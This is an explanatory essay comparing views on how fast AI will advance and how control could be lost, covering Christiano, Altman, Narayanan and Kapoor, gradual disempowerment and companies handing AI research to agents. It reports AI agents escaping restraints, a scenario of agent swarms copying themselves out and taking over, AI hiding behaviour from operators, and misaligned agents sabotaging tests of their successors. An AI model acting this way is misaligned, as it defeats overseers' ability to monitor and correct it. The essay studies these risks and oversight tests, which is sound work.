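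The 10 percent figure may exaggerate how far he had moved. He was choosing between two orders of magnitude, 1 percent and 10 percent, and his earlier estimate of 4 percent was already closer to 10 in ratio terms. His estimates also depend on what developers do. He put the risk at significantly more than 10 percent if they race ahead without precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as even odds of disaster if they go as fast as they can.

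### How a gradualist can expect danger soon

Christiano's view of continuity has always been about how AI progresses, not when it reaches a given level. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he gave timelines of 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040, which the host called relatively modest. He has since moved the date much closer, which is consistent with continuous progress.

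Continuous progress can also accelerate very quickly. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano imagined an AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If each further doubling took half as long as the one before, all of them together would take less than a year, so people could have less than a year to respond even without any discontinuity.

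According to Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Christiano thinks this could end with a swarm of AI agents inside a company gaining effective control of it and copying itself out. Billions of copies would then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the government. Christiano considers the timing highly uncertain but finds it plausible that all this could happen within 6 to 12 months.

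That scenario fits continuous progress in capability, but it fits Christiano's 2018 prediction badly. No four-year doubling of world output is under way, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his own test. In 2021 he said he would count his prediction as wrong if AI utterly transformed the world as early as 2025. AI has become very good at some kinds of work through visible intermediate steps, as he expected. But the economy has responded much less than his path requires, so Yudkowsky's expectation that it would lag behind looks better on this point.

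Some people who expect continuous progress would prefer it to start early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that if AGI comes soon, the leading developers will probably still be a few Western companies, which may find it easier to coordinate on safety than whoever would replace them. The essay concedes that, other things being equal, a later takeoff of the same speed would be safer because it leaves more time beforehand. Its case therefore depends on the current leaders actually coordinating, and Christiano does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

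### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a much more hopeful conclusion from a similar picture of progress. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that takeoff had already started and that AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he considered an early form of recursive self-improvement. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and thought robots might do useful physical tasks in 2027. By July 2026, Altman was saying that the singularity had arrived, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider.

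Altman calls the transition gentle because people adapt as it happens. For example, people are amazed when AI can write a good paragraph, but soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He argues that exponential growth looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back, but is one smooth curve. He expects some jobs to disappear, but also expects society to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

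The mathematical results that alarmed Christiano also confirm Altman's forecast of new insights in 2026 and support his view of the pace of progress, but they don't indicate whether that progress will be gentle. People can adapt to changes in their work or habits, but adapting does not help them regain control of a system that resists correction. Altman recognises this to some extent, since he wants developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His good outcome therefore depends on solving a problem that Christiano thinks developers may not solve in time.

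### Whether continuity leaves time to learn

If progress is continuous, people should be able to make their mistakes on weaker systems. The recent escapes by AI agents are the kind of smaller failure we would expect if this view is right. Researchers can now study real misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Christiano could only imagine in 2021.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how people would react to such warnings. In 2018 Christiano expected that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky replied that during the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had vaccines for most of their own people. He expected governments to respond to AI in the same leisurely way.

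Gradual danger may be easier to overlook than sudden danger. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* contrasts a slow takeoff with starting a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb, where there is one clear threshold and people can demand a safety argument before anyone crosses it. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may not carefully evaluate the risk of every small step. The author calls this a guess based on very few examples. Still, any safety rule that compares a new model only with the previous one can miss danger that builds up over many small steps.

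People can also draw the wrong lesson from weaker systems. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that understands just enough to avoid actions its operators would detect. The operators would see good behaviour and conclude that their methods worked. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does has reason to wait until it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour. People can therefore learn less from good behaviour, but just as much from bad behaviour.

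If six months brought as much progress as the past nine years, AI would advance as far in one month as it used to in a year and a half. By the time a month-long safety evaluation was finished, developers would have far more capable systems than the one it tested. Automated researchers might speed up safety work as well, and Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano hopes AI will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of success.

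He therefore wants developers to be able to slow down, and he thinks poor security could prevent that. If a company paused because its models were going wrong, a rival state that had stolen the models or the research could continue. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent such theft. Christiano estimates that fixing security would take at least a few months and possibly 6 to 12 months, which is about as long as the explosion he fears. He admits that few people share his view.

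## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think that people who debate takeoff are looking for AI's effects in the wrong place. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

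Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that decides its own future.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes a claim that is partly a description of present AI, partly a prediction and partly advice on how to treat it. The prediction is a median expectation, given without probabilities, and covers only a limited period in which AI becomes far more advanced than it is today. The paper does not say what comes after that. It argues that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

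### From a method to a changed economy

The essay treats the development of AI methods, the products that use them, and adoption as separate stages. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference talk from July, splits adoption in two and uses software engineering as the example. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference pair each stage with a way to measure it.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it | How to measure it |
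|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models learn to write code | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | Agents are unreliable, and errors are costly | Studies of how much users gain |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn how to use agents well | People change their habits slowly | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Teams might replace shared programs with software made just for them | Firms and laws must change | Economic indicators |

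A good benchmark score is weak evidence about the later stages. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of test tasks. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can hand those over, but if it fails unpredictably three times in ten on every task, the company can hand over very little. Narayanan's team found that the agent benchmarks it examined did not distinguish the two cases. The team then tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

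Slow adoption also slows product development, because some systems can improve only through use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and how people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of road testing could expand.

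People can also have a tool without using it much. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in those hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so developers can easily remove some of the barriers at this stage.

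Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their central steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, which let them rearrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan thinks AI will need a similar reorganisation of work, and that this reorganisation has barely begun, even in software.

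### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish's account of a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland, identifies this distinction as the core of the disagreement. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will become powerful, so they focus on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the step from capability to power, because institutions can decide which systems to deploy and under what constraints.

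Many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so redesigning the AI would not remove them. New medical treatments often need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. Other limits depend on permission, such as when a company decides whether an agent can spend money or change a production database.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. Competition can't change the limits that come from chaos theory, but it can pressure a company into giving an agent more access. An agent that steals a password also gains power that nobody chose to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the limits are "(and should be)" external. For permissions, "should be" matters most, because those limits will last only if people maintain them.

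The essay also calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. Narayanan argues that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit human performance at most tasks. A visitor from the ancient world would find modern people superintelligent, although modern brains are no better than ancient ones. He counts AI among these tools, so he considers the fair comparison to be between AI working alone and people working with AI.

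Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They believe chance plays such a large part in both tasks that skilled people are already close to the best possible result.

### Control at the point of deployment

If AI does good or harm only once someone deploys it, people have many chances to intervene, and the speed of capability growth matters less. According to the 2025 guide, control without alignment does not seem particularly hard. Companies can use ordinary safety engineering methods, such as auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They can also give each program only the access it needs, which is known as the principle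 of least privilege.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the example of phishing, in which fraudulent messages are sent to steal passwords, to show why it doesn't rely on the model to behave well. A model would need to know a great deal about the user to judge whether an email is part of a fraud, and giving it that information creates new security risks. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

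Narayanan expects many professionals to work somewhat like crane operators, who stay in charge while the machine does the heavy lifting. He is impatient with thought experiments in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people. He thinks such a world would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government even if the AI were aligned, and that the task is therefore to prevent it.

Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Programmers have had free tools for years that find software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems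 than attackers did. Governments can guard against biological attacks by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best, so they think restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous models by a few months at most, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions. But resilience needs money and cooperation between many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government's efforts have been underwhelming and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain at real risk. Their reassurance about misuse therefore depends on policies that governments have mostly not adopted.

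The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case but rejects the half about risk. He calls their original essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI, but he thinks AI's unforeseen abilities may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that someone can accept one half without the other, since the two rest on largely different arguments.

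### The AI Futures Project's reply

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about two years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's mid-2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the keenest adopters will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, but doctors started using chatbots without waiting for their employers. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

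Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors very differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Much of the wider use of AI was for routine work such as transcribing notes. The other figure covers "clinical decisions", a broader category than diagnosis, and the studies may have reached different doctors, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

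The reply's better point is that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter more than the average employer. AI companies face little regulation of their internal work and already know how to use their own models. They can develop a method, turn it into a tool and adopt it internally, so the barriers that slow adoption in hospitals hardly apply. If automated research at these companies leads to superintelligence, the AI Futures Project expects the superintelligence to help remove the barriers elsewhere.

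Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are external, so better technical design cannot overcome them. Their argument is convincing for drug trials but much less so for computer security, where an AI can do great damage with only network access.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that self-driving cars show a fixed limit on how fast AI can progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades self-driving cars have taken may only reflect how much data machines needed to learn, and future AI may need less. That would shorten some kinds of testing, but it would not make a slow disease develop faster in a trial.

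On superintelligence, the reply compares intelligence with size, which has no single definition, though a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The reply also argues that there is no reason to treat today's forecasting ability as the limit, because forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, first through the discovery of unusually good forecasters and then through better ways of combining their judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never treated human performance as fixed, and that AI will raise it further. This answer defends their definition better than their prediction, because AI could still outperform the people who use it.

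The two sides disagree most about control. The AI Futures Project thinks monitoring and restricted access will work on AI near the human level and buy time for better methods, but expects them to fail against a much more capable AI. It draws a comparison with an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still needs to know whether its staff are secretly working for Russia. Narayanan and Kapoor do not answer this comparison directly in their guide. They decline to reply point by point because they think the two worldviews start from such different premises that the sides end up talking past each other.

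Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and research could help settle the matter. The AI Futures Project replies that some people reasoned this way about Covid-19 in early March 2020, when predicting a pandemic still seemed to require unproven assumptions. Uncertainty is a poor reason to assume safety, but it doesn't show which precautions are justified. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic precautions mainly because these would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

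### The closed loop

O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual patterns of adoption, and that AI safety did not require extraordinary steps such as a pause. According to a footnote in the 2025 guide, however, the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement was achieved.

By July 2026 he was saying that the framework held "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, for instance through self-improvement. This possibility did not worry him much. A company that claims to have achieved self-improvement might mean only that a model suggests small design changes and software keeps the ones that work or, at the other extreme, that it has replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI.

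In September 2026 Narayanan went further in a Substack note, prompted by Anthropic's data on how much of the company's research is done by AI. He still expected humans to handle the work that is hard to specify, and so to remain a bottleneck. He considered that bottleneck essential for staying in control, because it gives people enough chances to check and redirect the process. He thought this safeguard can fail under "full" self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors in a closed loop. He wrote that regulating this loop is arguably much more important and tractable than setting compute thresholds, which are rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

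This is a significant concession because the original argument put the risks mainly at deployment. A closed loop is a way of developing AI, so people could lose control of it before the company releases anything. Narayanan still does not accept that superintelligence would follow, because he thinks the main obstacles are external. But he and Christiano now regard the same process as dangerous, though they disagree about how near it is and how far it would go.

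A rule against closed loops would also have to define "closed". A company could employ one person to approve every change without understanding any of them, and claim that a human was still involved. Regulators would have to judge whether staff understand the research well enough to stop it, which is harder to measure than computing power.

### The essay after twenty months

The economic predictions have held up best. In early 2026 Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment even among radiologists, whose jobs had once seemed vulnerable. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but Narayanan observes that they still need software engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He estimates that coding was only about a third of an engineer's job. The rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for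 the result.

These facts fit the normal-technology view, but they don't rule out competing views. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive change to begin inside AI companies, so it could also have expected an ordinary labour market at this stage. Twenty months is also a short time over which to test a prediction about decades.

The claims about AI itself have held up less well. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI. "Nowhere close" now looks too strong, although this does not amount to AI improving itself without human involvement.

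In his July talk, Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with a few exceptions, especially in narrow areas of mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Narayanan can reply that proofs are easy to check and that he has always expected AI to do best at work of that kind, but the exceptions are no longer minor. A mathematical proof cannot settle his and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The claim that control is not particularly hard has also become harder to defend since AI agents escaped their restraints in 2026, although ordinary security failures may explain much of what happened.

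Dan Williams, who writes the blog Conspicuous Cognition, sympathises with Narayanan and counts him among the "responsible" sceptics. These sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and don't think human abilities depend on anything a machine could never reproduce. But they doubt that self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world will all arrive within a few years. Williams thinks this doubt is a reasonable starting point, because changes that large and fast almost never happen.

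But Williams warns that this kind of caution has recently done badly at predicting AI capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven track records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning the Mathematical Olympiad gold that it went on to win in 2025. He knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence view, so he thinks sceptics must take seriously the possibility that it is right. He adds that their best arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

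If Williams is right, slow progress would give people more time to prepare for much more capable AI, but it wouldn't rule out such AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using the time to build resilience, but they see no need to plan beyond the period they consider. They also acknowledge that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

Narayanan does worry that people will gradually give up control even without a breakthrough, because AI companies encourage them to give an agent an instruction and accept whatever it produces. People who use AI for tasks they have not mastered can also lose what little skill they had. To avoid this, he spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and new ways of working with AI, but few employers give their staff that much time.

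## The view that control could be handed over gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a worry like Narayanan's into a theory about whole societies. It argues that humans could permanently lose their influence over the world even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power. This would happen because AI becomes a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, including worker, official, artist and companion.

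A gradual handover would be a passive loss of control on the scale of a civilisation. The idea had reached mainstream news by October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions partly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add that people also have a less obvious influence, because institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. An institution that treats people too badly loses their cooperation. Each time AI replaces people in one of these roles, the institution has one less reason to look after them.

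Most people live on wages, and because they can quit, they have some say in how firms behave. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers lose both their wages and that influence. They also have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what workers want.

When a government taxes its citizens' earnings, it benefits when they are healthy, educated and willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or another resource and can therefore neglect its citizens. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police to carry out their orders, but they would not if security forces were automated.

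Cultures used to need people to spread their ideas, so a culture that left its members unable to work or survive tended to disappear. AI can produce ideas, entertainment and companionship without depending on people in this way, and it could learn to exploit their psychological weaknesses.

Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation. "Only" seems too strong, since many countries support people who will never work again. But those people often have votes and working relatives, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work mattered.

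People could become richer during this process. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans have a shrinking share of influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

### Why it is costly to hold back alone

People who saw the danger in one sphere would probably turn to another for help. If wages fell, for example, voters could demand that the state tax AI and share out the revenue. But people would then depend on the state for their income just as the state came to depend less on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. These links between the economy, politics and public opinion could also protect people if they act early, while they still have money, votes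 and work that others need.

Competition discourages early action. A company whose managers discuss each decision for a day may lose customers to one whose AI agents decide in seconds. Every company might prefer that they all keep people in charge, but a company that does so alone loses business. Armies face the same problem with more at stake.

This could begin without fully autonomous companies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team may win work because it is faster, even if its output reflects values that people working without AI would not have chosen.

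The competitive pressure depends on what staying in charge requires. People slow everything down if they must understand and approve every decision, but the competitive disadvantage could be small if they only need to set long-term goals and keep a reliable way to change them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is much stronger in the first case.

### A ministry that hands over its decisions

Suppose a ministry rules on a million disability claims a year. A caseworker needs two hours to decide a claim and works 1,600 hours a year.

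| Stage | Caseworkers needed | What the ministry can still do |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every claim | 1,250 | Run the whole service without AI |
| AI drafts every decision, and people spend 15 minutes checking each | About 160 | Correct individual errors |
| People check one draft in a hundred | 2 | Estimate the error rate, if the checkers know the job |
| A second AI checks the first and writes a monthly summary | 0 | Read the summary |

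Each step saves money, and also helps claimants if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. But the ministry stops training caseworkers, and eventually nobody there has ever decided a claim. Suppose the AI has slowly become stricter about one illness because people who have it rarely appeal. The minister could order a review, but only another AI could carry it out. The minister could also switch the system off, but claimants would then have to wait while the ministry hired and trained more than a thousand people.

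*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this sequence in general terms. Institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, people lose the expertise and standing to contest AI decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. The loss need not be irreversible for a single ministry, which could rebuild its staff in a few years or borrow experts from abroad. Recovery would be far harder if courts, auditors, universities and foreign governments had also delegated their judgement to AI, because nobody would be left to teach the new staff.

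*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. Under its definition, permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. The ministry has lost its influence in one area of policy, but it still has a realistic way to get it back.

### Companies that plan to hand over AI research

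The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks the leading AI companies intend to go through much the same stages. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, while people read AI-written reports on experiments that AI agents ran. People don't have enough attention to monitor all the agents the companies hope to use. Piper imagines a head of research who has barely finished one report when the next arrives, and each report summarises work that experts no longer understand.

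The essay's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The companies plan to give up detailed oversight, but they have not announced plans to give up the power to stop. However, the ministry also keeps that power, which is of little help to a minister who can't tell when to use it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the process into three parts. Companies hand over the research work, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions about what to study, train and release. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors without any human direction, review or authorisation. The companies expect this to happen in 2027 or 2028. The handover of decisions is the least advanced, and senior staff still approve the most consequential ones.

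A hypothetical project shows why companies are unlikely to stop halfway. It takes people 100 hours: 80 of research work, 15 of review and 5 of decisions. Agents that are 20 times as fast cut the research work to 4 hours and the whole project to 24. If agents also do the review, the project takes just under 10 hours, and human decisions account for about half of that, up from 5 percent originally. Letting agents make the decisions too would nearly double the speed again. Narayanan values the human bottleneck as a safeguard, but the more a company automates, the more it could speed up by removing that safeguard.

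Review of AI agents' activity has already changed a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of this activity a week. AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts, or one in 2,000. Most flags may be trivial, so reading so few does not prove that serious problems get through. But Anthropic has not extensively tested the summaries or the human reviewers, so outsiders can't conclude that the process works either.

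Handoff could also turn a passive loss of control into an active one. A misaligned agent that helps train its successor could pass on its aims and sabotage the tests that would reveal them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", because each generation would inherit the misalignment and be more capable of causing harm. The cycle doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and a company could start it without knowing, since standard tests recently failed to distinguish companies' production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

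But the agent's aims would have to survive several rounds of training, and the loop could also improve alignment. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff speeds, suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that agents aligned well enough to make some progress on alignment would produce better-aligned successors, which would make more. Much therefore depends on how well aligned the first agents that companies trust with this work are, and on whether people can still check them.

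### Owners, voters and aligned AI

Davidson doubts that delegation would disempower everyone unless AI is misaligned. He argues that people would still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Wealthy people would also decide which culture to pay for. He accepts that most people could lose their influence this way, but a few people would then hold enormous power, so humanity as a whole would not have lost it.

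He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control. There are only dozens of them, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they would badly want to keep their power. He guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

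However, owning something or holding office does not guarantee real power. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. Similarly, a ministry's AI might faithfully pursue the ministry's targets while the minister signs whatever it produces. But English kings lost their power partly through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, so their history is weak evidence that rulers can lose power without anyone noticing.

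Davidson's case relies most on truthful advisers. He says handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and he would give everyone an AI to represent their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates as a remedy, but they are less confident that competition would allow for such delegates. Advice also helps only if people follow it, and governments have done too little about climate change despite decades of clear scientific warnings.

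Davidson tried to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. Everyone still has access to good advice, but most people stop wanting it and adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Those who insist on truthful AI end up controlling a shrinking share of resources.

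### Resistance and reversal

Gradual change also gives people time to object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sociological critique, faults such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance as AI displaces skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, so he thinks a permanent, worldwide loss of control is less likely than a future with branches and reversals.

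These are good reasons to doubt a smooth slide into disempowerment, but Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. A strike works because employers need the strikers, so it would lose its force once AI could replace them. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still hard to see. Differences between countries help for longer, because a country that keeps its own experts can show others what they have lost and help them recover it.

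### Measuring what people can still take back

The amount of work AI does is a poor measure of how much control people have lost. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A minister who no longer decides individual claims is still in control if the ministry can detect a bad policy and change it. *Who's in Charge?* likewise does not count deference to AI as disempowerment in itself.

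Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking society-wide measures, such as labour's share of income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These would show how fast delegation is spreading, but not whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore scores people's present influence separately from the chance that they will lose it permanently. Small losses of influence may also go unnoticed in any single year, so *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends monitoring military systems over long periods.

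Tests inside an organisation can be more exact. Pistillo and colleagues propose several for AI companies:

- Plant flaws in agents' work, such as a hidden security hole, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.
- Give managers deliberately bad proposals from agents and record how many they reject.
- Publish a list of decisions that only people may make, and report every case in which an agent made one anyway.
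- Time how long people take to notice a problem, review it and fix it.

American airport security already uses the first method by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Reviewers who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they normally perform. The timing test can reveal delays between detecting a problem and stopping the agent. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

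None of these tests measures whether an organisation could manage without its agents. The ministry could find out by having people decide a few thousand claims each year without seeing the AI's drafts. This would take only a handful of caseworkers and would preserve the skills the ministry would need to take the work back.

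## Whether progress has been steady so far

How much time organisations have to introduce such tests depends on how steadily AI improves. The history of other technologies is some guide, and AI itself has now been measured for several years.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent years looking for sudden jumps in past technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the strength of chess programs.

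For each trend, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress and converted each new record into years of progress at that rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was growing by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

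Ten events produced large, robust jumps. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in how fast a short message could be sent.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump. But the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere counted big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. He assumes a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the rate 8 percent.

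Sudden jumps in technological progress were most common in single features of a product. The Paris Gun of 1918 could fire a shell about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. General capability is a much broader measure than altitude, so this pattern slightly favours steady progress in AI. It also suggests that a sudden record on one benchmark may be weak evidence of a jump in general capability.

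Some jumps occurred because a technology had to pass a threshold before its progress counted towards the measure. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The first aeroplane to make the crossing was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Grace notes that people could have predicted a similar jump in the speed of intercontinental weapons by following the range and speed of rockets.

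The study includes two trends from AI. Chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

However, ten years is a demanding standard in a field that moves this fast. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply it by more than 100,000, taking an agent from five hours of work to more than 300 working years. A far smaller jump could still leave regulators unprepared, so AI Impacts' results are better evidence about how often technologies jump than about how safe a smaller jump would be.

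How far a technology jumps ahead of its trend also depends on the trend line chosen. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been growing faster than exponentially. The faster curve implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

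### How smooth improvement can look sudden

AI researchers also disagreed about sudden jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which small language models did no better than chance while larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

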